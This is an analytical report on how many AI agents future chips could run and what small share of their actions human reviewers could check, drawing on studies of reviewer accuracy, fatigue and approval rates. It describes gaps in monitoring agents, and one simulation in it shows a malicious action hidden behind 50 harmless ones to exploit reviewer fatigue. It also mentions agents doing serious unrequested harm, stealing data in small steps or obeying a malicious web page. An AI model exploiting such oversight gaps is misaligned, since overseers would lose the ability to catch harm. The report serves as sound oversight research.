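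| 8,000 | 20 billion | 400 million | 118 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 120 million | 35 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10 million | 3 |

The number of agents that the same chips can run with the same model varies 40-fold depending on how much text each agent has to read. Coding agents belong in the lower rows of the table because their requests average around 25,000 tokens, and long sessions can reach several hundred thousand.

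The bottom row is probably too pessimistic. Epoch AI treated every request as a new one, so the chips process all 128,000 tokens again before writing the next 1,000. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that real agents mostly reread what they have already seen, and the operator can keep the cache from one step to the next. This saves a lot of computation but uses more memory. A GB300 rack has 20.7 terabytes of memory, enough for the model's weights and about 60 sessions of 128,000 tokens per chip. These sessions could not all write at 50 tokens a second, because the chips would have to read each session's cache for every token it writes. The practical number per chip is somewhere between 3 and 60.

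Benchmarks have begun to measure this directly. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* tested an open Chinese model with 384 concurrent agent sessions, or 48 per chip on a group of eight. It compared two Nvidia chips, one with 50% more memory than the other. The chip with more memory had higher throughput, but the two performed about equally well relative to hardware cost.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, replays recorded coding sessions and adds agents as long as each one still runs at an acceptable speed. It reports the result as agents per megawatt, because electricity is scarce in many places where companies want to build data centers. An operator can fit more agents on the same chips by letting each one run more slowly, so the result depends heavily on what speed counts as acceptable. vLLM (2026), a project that makes software for serving models,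 describes the engineering problem as improving this trade-off between the number of agents and their speed.

The number of agents the available chips could run also depends on the kind of work the agents do. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that a chatbot and an agent operating a computer can need very different proportions of arithmetic, memory speed and memory size, so a figure for coding agents may not apply to agents that book travel.

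### Agents on the chips shipped through 2027

The largest recent estimate comes from Jason Li at Epoch AI, in *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?* (October 2026). Its starting point is not FLOP but the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processors, because a shortage of it limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, summarise the steps:

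1. Project how much high-bandwidth memory suppliers will ship from 2025 through 2027.
2. Work out how many GB300 chips, or their equivalents, manufacturers could build with it.
3. Multiply by the number of agents that each GB300 could run at once.

The available chips could run an estimated 33 to 171 million concurrent sessions of today's most capable models. The same hardware could support about 1.9 billion sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which takes much less computing power to run.

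Those results differ by a factor of 11 to 58, entirely because of the third step. Anyone can load an open model like DeepSeek's onto chips and count the sessions. Outsiders can't do that with a closed model, so they have to infer its needs from other evidence, such as what an hour of an agent's time costs. The frontier figure is less certain because prices include profit margins that developers don't publish.

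If each chip ran 48 sessions, as in the SemiAnalysis test, 1.9 billion DeepSeek agents would need about 40 million chips. Dividing the frontier estimate by the same number of chips gives roughly one to four agents per chip. Epoch AI may have assumed a different number of sessions per chip for DeepSeek, which would change both the number of chips and the number of frontier agents on each.

Li and Bye also express the result in working hours. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a 40-hour job, so the frontier agents would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers. Li and Bye acknowledge that hours are a poor guide to the value of the work, because agents can be much faster than people and the quality of their work varies. When Epoch AI tried six models, including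 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its staff's tasks in November 2026, none met its standard for an employee.

The raw number of sessions is more useful for oversight, because an agent whose work falls short of an employee's still edits files and sends messages, and a reviewer may need longer to check its work.

The estimate leaves out chips shipped before 2025, but this matters little because the stock has been growing so quickly that they will be a small part of it by the end of 2027. The assumption about models matters far more. Frontier agents in 2027 will run on newer models, which could need several times as much hardware per session as today's, or less if developers find ways to serve them more efficiently.

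### How fast capacity is growing

According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Li measures raw power in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind that chips use to run models. The 4.6-fold figure uses an index that Li introduced the same month, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. If new chips improve more in memory and communication than in arithmetic, the capacity to run agents grows faster than raw computing power suggests.

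In May, Epoch AI had projected slower growth. It found that arithmetic capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and memory speed 4.1-fold, and expected the slower of the two to determine the long-run growth rate. The difference may come partly from the choice of period and partly from how the index weights its components. The 4.6-fold figure also covers only one year. Epoch AI infers the number of chips indirectly, by dividing chipmakers' reported revenue by an estimated average price.

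The choice of rate makes a large difference within two years. If the example company's 200 agents increased in line with the world's capacity, it would have:

| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Agents after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold | 8.7 months | about 1,350 |
| 3.4-fold | 6.8 months | about 2,300 |
| 4.6-fold | 5.5 months | about 4,200 |

The company would have to hire and train reviewers at the same rate to keep its examined share at 1.1%.

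All three rates hold the model fixed. A customer who is content with today's level of ability will also gain from better software and smaller models. Epoch AI found, in *The plunging price of thought* (September 2026), that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. Some of that fall comes from the better chips in the table, so multiplying it by the chips' rate of improvement would count those gains twice. Even so, the number of agents at a fixed level of ability could grow much faster than the number at the frontier, though many customers will spend the savings on a stronger model instead of more agents.

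### Why fewer agents will run

The chips could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents if they did nothing else, but companies also need chips to train new models and test ideas. If every owner matched OpenAI's 2025 share of 44% for running models, there would be capacity for 15 to 75 million agents. Some of that capacity would go to chatbots, search summaries and other services that don't involve agents.

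Organizations that don't make frontier models control many of the chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. They can rent more, and other owners, such as Google, have strong models. But an estimate that puts a frontier agent on every chip assumes that every owner would consider this the best use of its hardware.

Chips need a building, cooling and electricity before they can run anything. Li and Bye warn that data centre construction could delay their use. If chips took six months to go into service, for example, those shipped in the second half of 2027 would add no agents until 2028. Shipments are growing so fast that those chips would make up a large part of the three-year total.

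Epoch AI's publications differ on whether there will be enough paying demand for so many agents. In May 2026, Epoch estimated that demand for tokens at current prices was growing about tenfold a year, against 3.4-fold for supply, and concluded that a shortage was likely near. It noted that Anthropic had already reduced customers' quotas at peak hours. In October, Li and Bye raised the possibility of a glut. If leading developers' revenues keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027, but selling just a fifth of the projected capacity, at the prices developers now charge outside programs for access, would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion.

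These findings conflict less than they seem to. Token counts include output from cheap models and all the text that agents reread, so they can grow much faster than spending. The May estimate also had wide ranges, with demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens written per second and supply at 500 million to 20 billion, so even then it allowed for either a shortage or a large surplus.

The October figures also imply that an hour of a frontier agent's time costs between $9 and $90, depending on which ends of the two ranges belong together. At those prices, customers spending $1 trillion a year could run between 1 and 13 million agents nonstop, well below what the hardware could support. Prices will probably change, though. If they fell 47% a quarter until the end of 2027, the same money would buy about 24 times as many hours at today's level of ability, and chip supply could become the limit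 again.

A developer that cannot sell its capacity can use the idle chips for research, where each extra agent costs it little more than electricity. The million copies in AI 2027 were research assistants inside the company and had no customers. Research use may also have limits. Epoch AI argued in July 2026 that even with millions of automated researchers, progress could depend on how well they can divide up the work and recombine the results. A company that runs into those limits would have less reason to run more agents.

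### How many are running now

Nobody publishes a count of running agents, but token traffic gives a rough idea, and agents already account for much of it. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and people used 1.4 trillion, according to Downing. Among OpenAI's business customers, Codex produced 64% of the combined output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026, according to an OpenAI figure cited by vLLM.

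Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. If agents read 25 tokens for each one they write, and write 50 a second, that usage equals about 18,000 agents running at any moment, or about one for every five employees. By August, OpenAI's research organisation had a much higher ratio, with roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work.

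The same method gives a figure for the world:

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens read or written | Exponential View's estimate, which Epoch AI cites: 40 quadrillion a quarter | 5 billion a second |
| Tokens written | 1 for every 25 read | 190 million a second |
| Tokens that agents write | 84%, as on OpenRouter | 160 million a second |
| Agents writing at any moment | 50 tokens a second each | about 3 million |

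The ratio of reading to writing is the weakest of these assumptions. If agents read 128 tokens for each one they write, the estimate falls from 3 million to about 650,000. OpenRouter's customers also probably use agents more than most people do, and if the agents' share were 50%, the original estimate would fall to about 2 million. However, the method doesn't count agents that are waiting for a program to finish or a person to reply. Agents in interactive sessions at Anthropic spent 80% of the time waiting, so the number of open sessions could be several times higher.

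In Epoch AI's middle case, Nvidia's newest chips could already have run 120 million agents on a Kimi-sized model by early 2026. Three million agents at that time would be 2.5% of that capacity. But both Google's traffic and the world's had been growing about tenfold a year. Another year at that rate would bring the number of agents to about 30 million, close to the low end of what Li expects the chips shipped through 2027 to support.

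## How much agent work a person can check

How much a reviewer achieves depends on the hours they spend reviewing, the number of actions they check in an hour and the proportion of faults they notice. In the example company, each of the five reviewers checks 360 actions a day. The calculations so far have assumed that these reviewers recognise harm whenever they see it, but experiments suggest that people checking agents' work often miss it.

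### Who could do the reviewing

There seems to be no published count of people who review AI agents for a living. Most people who do this work probably have another job title. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems that organisations were using or piloting. The main users were the organisation's own employees in 52% of cases and outside customers in 40%. In the teams the researchers interviewed, the people using the agent's output typically did the final check.

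These users had plenty of opportunities to check. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. If a step is roughly one action, an agent taking 100 actions an hour would take ten steps in six minutes. But the data are from 2025 and come disproportionately from the researchers' professional networks. They also don't show how well anyone checked.

Without a count of reviewers, the best one can do is set some outer limits:

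| Group | People | Reviewer-hours a day at one hour each | At six hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| US knowledge workers | 100 million | 100 million | 600 million |
| Software developers worldwide | 30 million | 30 million | 180 million |
| Staff of one leading AI developer | 5,000 | 5,000 | 30,000 |

The first headcount is the estimate Li and Bye used for comparison with agents' working hours. The other two are round assumptions, and a reader with better figures can scale the rows in proportion. The six-hour column is an upper limit that no economy could approach, because almost nobody would be left to do anything else.

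Headcounts also overstate the supply of overseers because few people can judge any particular piece of work. A tax lawyer can't check a change to a hospital's database, for example. People at the companies that build agents know the most about how agents fail, but they are by far the smallest group in the table.

### How fast people can check

An agent writes much faster than a person can read. An adult typically reads non-fiction at 240 words a minute, or about 5 tokens a second, while a typical agent writes about 50 tokens a second. Keeping up with one agent would take nine or ten people reading without a break.

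In the example, a reviewer checks one action a minute. If an agent writes continuously and takes 100 actions an hour, it produces about 1,350 words per action, which would take more than five minutes to read. In one minute, the reviewer could read less than a fifth of that and would have no time left to think about it. In practice, the reviewer would look at the command itself and perhaps a line of explanation.

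For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model read the full records of failed agent runs, but left out seven that exceeded 200,000 characters. They reasoned that no human or model reads that much in one pass. A person reading 240 words a minute would need almost two and a half hours to read 200,000 characters of ordinary prose.

Checking code is slower than reading prose. Guides to inspecting human-written code commonly recommend a limit of a few hundred lines an hour, because reviewers who go faster tend to find fewer faults. At 300 lines an hour, someone who reviews code for six hours a day could inspect 1,800 lines.

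*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how fast people check agents' code. The researchers timed 36 people, aged 19 to 35, who each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, an error that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

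At the slower pace, a reviewer with six hours could finish about 33 such tasks a day, and at the faster pace about 62. The study can't establish that slowing down would catch far more defects, because the researchers did not assign anyone to work quickly or slowly. People who found a defect then needed extra time to fix it, so some of the five-minute difference is a result of catching the defect.

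### How many faults reviewers catch

The participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| What the participant did | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made any check beyond the required automatic one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
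| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all of these steps.)

Nearly all participants checked something, but many of the checks could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not realise what it meant.

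Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to which work needs a second look. Participants missed a defect 43 times, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.14 for defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed.

A second reviewer would help less than the average suggests with defects that almost everyone overlooks. Participants fixed the easiest defect 75% of the time and the hardest 8% of the time. If two people checked independently, the chance of at least one fixing the defect would rise to about 94% for the easiest and 15% for the hardest.

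Feedback may help more. After participants saw how their first three solutions had performed, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the last three. They were also more practised by then, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The result is still encouraging for organisations that plant errors in the work that reviewers check, provided they tell the reviewers afterwards what they missed.

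A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task where the checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in that second group, so the drop may be much smaller than it looks.

These were short exercises with artificial defects, and some participants said the low stakes gave them little reason to try hard. Professionals working on their own systems might do better, but they take shortcuts too. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 13 of whom had at least seven years of programming experience. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned with it, monitored it and reviewed the results. They found agent-written code difficult to review, and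 some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.

That shortcut would have missed every silent defect in the experiment, since all of them passed the automatic checks. The interviews can't show how common the shortcut is, because 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all 17 used agents regularly. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight, which is sensible when most of the agent's work is fine.

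### What approval rates show

Permission prompts involve a much quicker check. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's Manual mode stops the agent before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (instructions typed to the operating system) or reach the network, so that the user can approve or refuse them. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these prompts, and by August the figure was 97%.

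A high approval rate does not show that users are careless. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 commands are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse only those five and approve 99.5%. A reviewer who refused 30 commands at random would approve fewer, 97%, but would probably let all five dangerous ones through. The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, because users may have become less careful or the agents may have proposed fewer bad commands.

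The approval rate also leaves out every command that ran without a prompt. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run automatically. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Anthropic tested whether people notice danger, using the 1,053 paid testers whose results it compared with its classifier's. Partway through each tester's coding session, it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command.

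The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where none of their own files were at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But people also approve harmful actions in real projects. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and in 6.3% of those with manual approval, the agent had done serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Because the sample contained only flagged sessions, this figure doesn't measure how often such harm happens overall.

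People did much better in a browser game in which they approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. The average player caught about 66% of the threats. Players missed 11.7% of even the most obvious ones, such as a command to delete everything on the machine.

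The players had two large advantages over Anthropic's testers. They knew they were looking for threats, and about 34% of the commands were threats. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. A reviewer who refused nearly every command at work would stop the agents from getting much done.

The 13.6% is probably the better guide for a reviewer facing a long stream of mostly harmless actions, though it may be too low for someone protecting their own data. Suppose 10 of the example company's 1,280 daily irreversible actions were harmful. Reviewers who checked all 1,280 would stop one or two of the ten if they caught 13.6% of harmful actions, and six or seven if they caught 66%.

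### What fatigue does to a reviewer

The 13.6% is an average over short and long sessions. Anthropic found that testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start.

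If fatigue or habit does explain the drop, the example company has a serious problem, because each of its reviewers checks 360 actions a day, 310 of them after the first 50. Shorter shifts would help only if people recover between them, which the test did not examine.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how this kind of decline would affect safety. He collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, deliberately including many hard cases. He labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. An AI model gave each action a risk score, with fixed rules handling the clear cases. The system sent every action above a chosen score to a simulated reviewer and let the others run.

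The simulated reviewer is perfect up to some capacity C. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%:

reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − C)

With a capacity of 25, for example, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th review, 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan then varied how many actions the system sent for review:

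| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, the company would miss fewer dangerous actions if it left some actions unreviewed, because reviewing low-risk actions leaves the reviewer less attention for dangerous ones. An attacker could exploit this. In another of Turan's simulations, hiding one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones gave it a 40% chance of approval when the system sent most routine actions to the reviewer.

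Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which he did not fit to data from real people. The simulated reviewer also works alone and never recovers. If three reviewers with a capacity of 50 each shared the 125 actions, each would check about 42 and they would miss nothing, so reviewing everything would be safest. The simulation is a good argument against overloading a reviewer, but it gives no reason to review less when more people are available.

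The simulation is too optimistic about fresh reviewers. Turan assumes they catch every dangerous action, but Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% even early in a session. A realistic catch rate might start much lower and fall by less, which could make the best share of actions to review quite different.

### When reviewers disagree

Reviewers can also reach different verdicts because they disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Turan had three reviewers label the same 125 actions and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. The result was 0.52, which researchers usually call moderate. A pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe, while a cautious one labelled 45 safe.

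However, a language model played all three reviewers, so the 0.52 does not measure human agreement. Real colleagues might agree more because they share training and know their company's systems, or less because they have different responsibilities. The set also contained many deliberately ambiguous actions, which would lower agreement among any reviewers.

Disagreement between reviewers makes review quality harder to measure. If a company plants a borderline action and a reviewer approves it, the company can't tell whether the reviewer was inattentive or more tolerant of risk. Planted errors should therefore be actions that every reviewer would refuse after a careful look. The company also needs a written rule for borderline cases, because otherwise the outcome depends on who is on duty.

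### When reviewers receive only the doubtful cases

Reviewers can cover more work if they see only the cases that the agent is likely to get wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, estimated how many cases people would need to review under such an arrangement. They gave 16 agent systems 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent stated its confidence, and answers below a chosen level would go to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

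reliability = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × reviewers' accuracy)

Working alone, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the questions correctly and Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To meet a reliability target of 76%, people would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones, so reviewers would spend less time on answers that were already right.

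If each review took ten minutes, the example company's 30 reviewer-hours would allow 180 reviews a day, enough for about 460 of GPT-5.4's cases or 610 of Sonnet 5's. If the target were raised to 85%, every system would need people to review more than 90% of its cases, so the same five reviewers could support fewer than 200 cases a day.

All of these figures assume that reviewers resolve 90% of the cases they receive, a rate that Chatrath and colleagues did not measure. On that assumption, the estimated reliability with Sonnet 5 was 85.6%. If reviewers resolved only half of their cases, it would be about 74%, below the 76% target. Reviewers may well do worse than usual here, because they receive the cases that the agent found hardest.

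### Whether reviewers lose their skill

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues, as Mitchell and colleagues do, that people who hand work over to AI get less practice and so become worse at reviewing it. In the article's example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them might lose the feel for strategic omissions. The argument holds only if reviewing depends on skill at the underlying work and people lose that skill when they stop doing the work.

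Some evidence suggests that programming skill matters. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the percentages are rough. But the results suggest that a company can't make up for weak programming skills by giving people more practice at supervising agents.

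The evidence that reviewers lose the skill is weaker. The article's lawyer is a hypothetical example. The article also cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors around 55% of the time when the automation missed a problem or gave a faulty prompt, even though they had the information to catch the automation's error. This shows that people can trust automation too much, but pilots who had lost none of their flying skill might do the same.

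Much of the remaining evidence is self-reported. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53, and some of them worried about losing skills. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said their own coding skills were "getting rusty". These worries are plausible, but people who are often confident about code they have misjudged may also misjudge their own decline. A better test would give the same reviewers work with planted errors every few months and compare those who still do such work themselves with those who only review it.

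Reviewers can also lose familiarity with a particular system while keeping their general skill. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude writes roughly 90% of the code for Claude Code, and its team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. The same is probably true of many large handwritten programs, but someone who wrote the neighbouring code knows which assumptions a change might break. A reviewer who is new to all of the code must take the time to work them out or trust the tests.

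The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without AI, as airlines require of pilots, and Mitchell and colleagues ask for something similar. If the example company's reviewers spent one day in five doing the work themselves, they would average 1,440 checks a day instead of 1,800. That might be worthwhile if it kept their skills from declining, but it would do little to familiarize them with the code the agents wrote in the meantime.

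## What share of agent actions people could examine

If agents filled every AI chip that manufacturers ship from 2025 through 2027, a million people reviewing full time could examine between 0.07% and 0.36% of their actions. The calculation has six inputs, most of them assumptions:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Agents running at once | 33 to 171 million | Li's estimate for today's most capable models |
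| Hours each agent works per week | 168 | Assumes that agents never stop |
| Actions per agent-hour | 120 | Assumed |
| Reviewers | 1 million | Assumed |
| Hours each person reviews per week | 40 | Assumed, with no time for breaks or meetings |
| Actions checked per reviewer-hour | 60 | Assumed, as in the example company |

In a week, 33 million agents would work 5.5 billion hours and 171 million would work 28.7 billion. The reviewers would work 40 million hours, so each reviewer-hour would have to cover about 140 to 720 agent-hours. If all 100 million US knowledge workers, the group Li and Bye use for comparison, reviewed agents instead of doing their current jobs, each reviewer-hour would still have to cover 1.4 to 7.2 agent-hours.

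At 120 actions an hour, the smaller fleet takes 665 billion actions a week and the larger one takes 3.4 trillion. The million reviewers check 2.4 billion actions a week, which is 0.36% of the smaller fleet's total or 0.07% of the larger fleet's.

### Changing the inputs

The formula only multiplies and divides, so doubling any one input either doubles the examined share or halves it.

| Change | Share with 33 million agents | Share with 171 million agents |
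|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36% | 0.07% |
| 100 million reviewers | 36% | 7% |
| People review for 30 hours a week | 0.27% | 0.05% |
| Each check takes five minutes | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Agents get only 44% of the chips | 0.82% | 0.16% |

The number of agents matters most because it is so uncertain. If the same chips ran 1.9 billion agents on a model that needs less compute, the million reviewers would examine about 0.006% of the actions. If there were only about three million agents, as token traffic suggests there were in early 2026, the reviewers would examine 4%.

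The action rate is the easiest assumption to replace with data, because several groups published logs of agents at work in 2026. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about eight months of logs from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex. The agents made 432,510 tool calls in 2,783 hours of response time, or about 155 an hour. Response time includes the model's writing and the running of its tools, but not the time the agent waits for the user's next request. Those waits made up 92% of session time. Counting them as running time would lower the rate to about 12 calls an hour, but the estimate of 33 to 171 million is for agents that work nonstop.

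*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studied a much larger group, 3.2 million GitHub Copilot users sampled during one week in June 2026. The average turn had 7.6 tool calls and lasted 396 seconds, or 69 calls an hour. Dividing the median number of calls by the median turn length gives a much higher rate, about 230 an hour, because a few very long turns raise the average length. The averages are better for estimating a fleet's total actions, because their ratio equals total calls divided by total time.

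*Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) reports on a research agent in Microsoft's logs of its own office products. The median gap between the agent's model calls was 8.4 seconds. An agent that kept up that pace would make about 430 model calls an hour, which suggests an upper end for the number of actions an agent takes in that time. Real agents would take fewer actions, because some gaps last for many minutes and some model calls lead to no action.

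| Source of the rate | Actions per agent-hour | Share with 33 million agents | Share with 171 million agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, averages | 69 | 0.63% | 0.12% |
| Assumption | 120 | 0.36% | 0.07% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 155 | 0.28% | 0.05% |
| Liu and colleagues, medians | 230 | 0.19% | 0.04% |
| Arya and colleagues, median gap | 430 | 0.10% | 0.02% |

The assumed rate of 120 is between the two best measurements, so it seems reasonable for coding agents. Nobody has published a comparable rate for agents across the whole economy.

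Tool calls also include many steps that change nothing. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) gathered 28.5 million tool calls that agents made while working on public GitHub projects. File operations, which include viewing, searching and editing, made up 39.9% of them, and shell commands made up 37.4%. Much of the rest was setup and progress tracking.

A company could exclude calls that only read from review. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, replayed 1,209 harmless agent runs from two benchmarks and found that a rule that stops calls that write something would have stopped 1,895 of 8,761 calls, or about 22%. If the same proportion held for the developers' agents, about 34 of their 155 calls an hour would change anything, and the examined share would rise to between 0.25% and 1.3%. But the benchmarks are mostly office and customer service tasks, and coding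 agents may write more or less often. Reviewers would also have less context, because what an agent has read often explains what it does next.

In mid-2026, by contrast, GitHub Copilot users could have checked all of their own agents' tool calls. The sampled users' agents made 774.7 million calls in the week, or about 242 per user, though the true figure could be higher because the sample may omit some calls. At one call a minute, checking them would have taken the average user about four hours, and few people would want to spend half a day a week on this.

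### How quickly the share falls

If capacity keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, the rate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and the number of reviewers stays the same, the examined share after *t* years is:

share = starting share × 4.6^(−*t*)

The share halves every 5.5 months. A starting share of 0.36% would fall to 0.08% in a year and 0.02% in two. Doubling the number of actions reviewers can examine, for example with better software or twice as many people, would delay the decline by 5.5 months.

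To keep the share constant, the number of reviewers would have to grow from one million to 4.6 million after one year, 21 million after two, and about 97 million after three. That last figure is nearly the number of knowledge workers in the United States today.

This assumes that companies use all the new capacity for agents, and that each agent needs the same amount of hardware and acts at the same rate as before. Epoch AI's evidence on demand allows for either full use or a glut. In a glut, the number of agents would depend on how much customers were willing to spend. If spending grew fivefold a year, as leading developers' revenues had been, the share would still halve about every 5.2 months at constant prices. It would halve more slowly if customers spent the extra money on stronger models instead of more agents.

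### What a random sample can find

Random sampling is the cheapest way to use a small number of reviewers. If they examine a share *f* of all actions, chosen at random, and *k* of the actions are harmful, the chance that they look at one or more of the harmful ones is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

The last column of this table also assumes that reviewers recognise only 13.6% of the harmful actions they see, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands.

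| Harmful actions in the week | Chance of seeing one at 0.36% | At 0.07% | Chance of recognising one at 0.36% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36% | 0.07% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 30% | 7% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 50% | 39% |

A million reviewers would probably miss a single disastrous action, but would almost certainly see at least one example of a fault that occurs thousands of times.

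Random checks that find no harm also put a limit on how common harm is likely to be, as with the example company's 1,800 checks. If a proportion *p* of all actions is harmful, the chance that *n* random checks find nothing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. If reviewers check 300,000 random actions and find no harm, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 100,000 actions are harmful. Checking that many would take 125 people one week.

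A limit of 1 harmful action in 100,000 may be good enough for a single company. The example company's agents take 160,000 actions a day, so it could expect fewer than two harmful ones a day. But across 665 billion actions a week, the same rate would allow 6.65 million harmful ones. If reviewers recognised only 13.6% of faults, the sample would support a limit of only about 1 in 13,600, which would allow about 49 million harmful actions a week.

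Even if all one million reviewers spent the week checking actions at random, and would have recognised any fault but found none, about 830 of the 665 billion actions could still be harmful. Whether that is acceptable depends on the most harm one action can do.

Sampling is more useful when many agents run on the same model, because they tend to share its flaws. Suppose a model misuses a certain command once in every million actions. Across the smaller fleet, this would happen about 665,000 times a week. The reviewers would see about 2,400 of those cases and, at the testers' rate, recognise about 330. The developer could then correct the model for everyone. Sampling helps less with isolated failures, such as one agent following a malicious instruction from a single web page, because they don't recur across the fleet.

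Reviewers also have to decide whether to sample single actions or whole sessions. Suppose an agent steals data in 20 steps during one session. If reviewers sample 0.36% of all actions, they have a 7% chance of seeing at least one step, but a step such as copying a file may look innocent on its own. If they sample 0.36% of sessions and read each in full, they would see the whole theft if they picked that session, but their chance of picking it is only 0.36%. Reading whole sessions works better only if it makes people about twenty times as likely to recognise what happened.

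That may be realistic for a theft in many small steps, but probably not for an agent that deletes a database with one command. Reviews of whole sessions are also hard to schedule because session lengths vary so much. In the logs from Zhu and colleagues, the median session had 25 tool calls, but 1% of sessions had more than 1,400, which would take about three working days to review at one call a minute.

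### Reviewing only what nobody can undo

In the example company, five reviewers could check every irreversible action. But if 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated from its customers' traffic, all the agents that the chips could run would take between 5.3 and 27.6 billion irreversible actions a week. A million reviewers could check 45% of them at the low end of that range and 9% at the high end.

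Checking them all would take 2.2 to 11.5 million full-time reviewers. That workforce would be enormous but conceivable, and the work could be spread across the people who use agents. If 100 million knowledge workers each spent an hour per working day on it, they could make 30 billion checks a week, slightly more than the higher figure requires. For three million agents, about 200,000 full-time reviewers would be enough.

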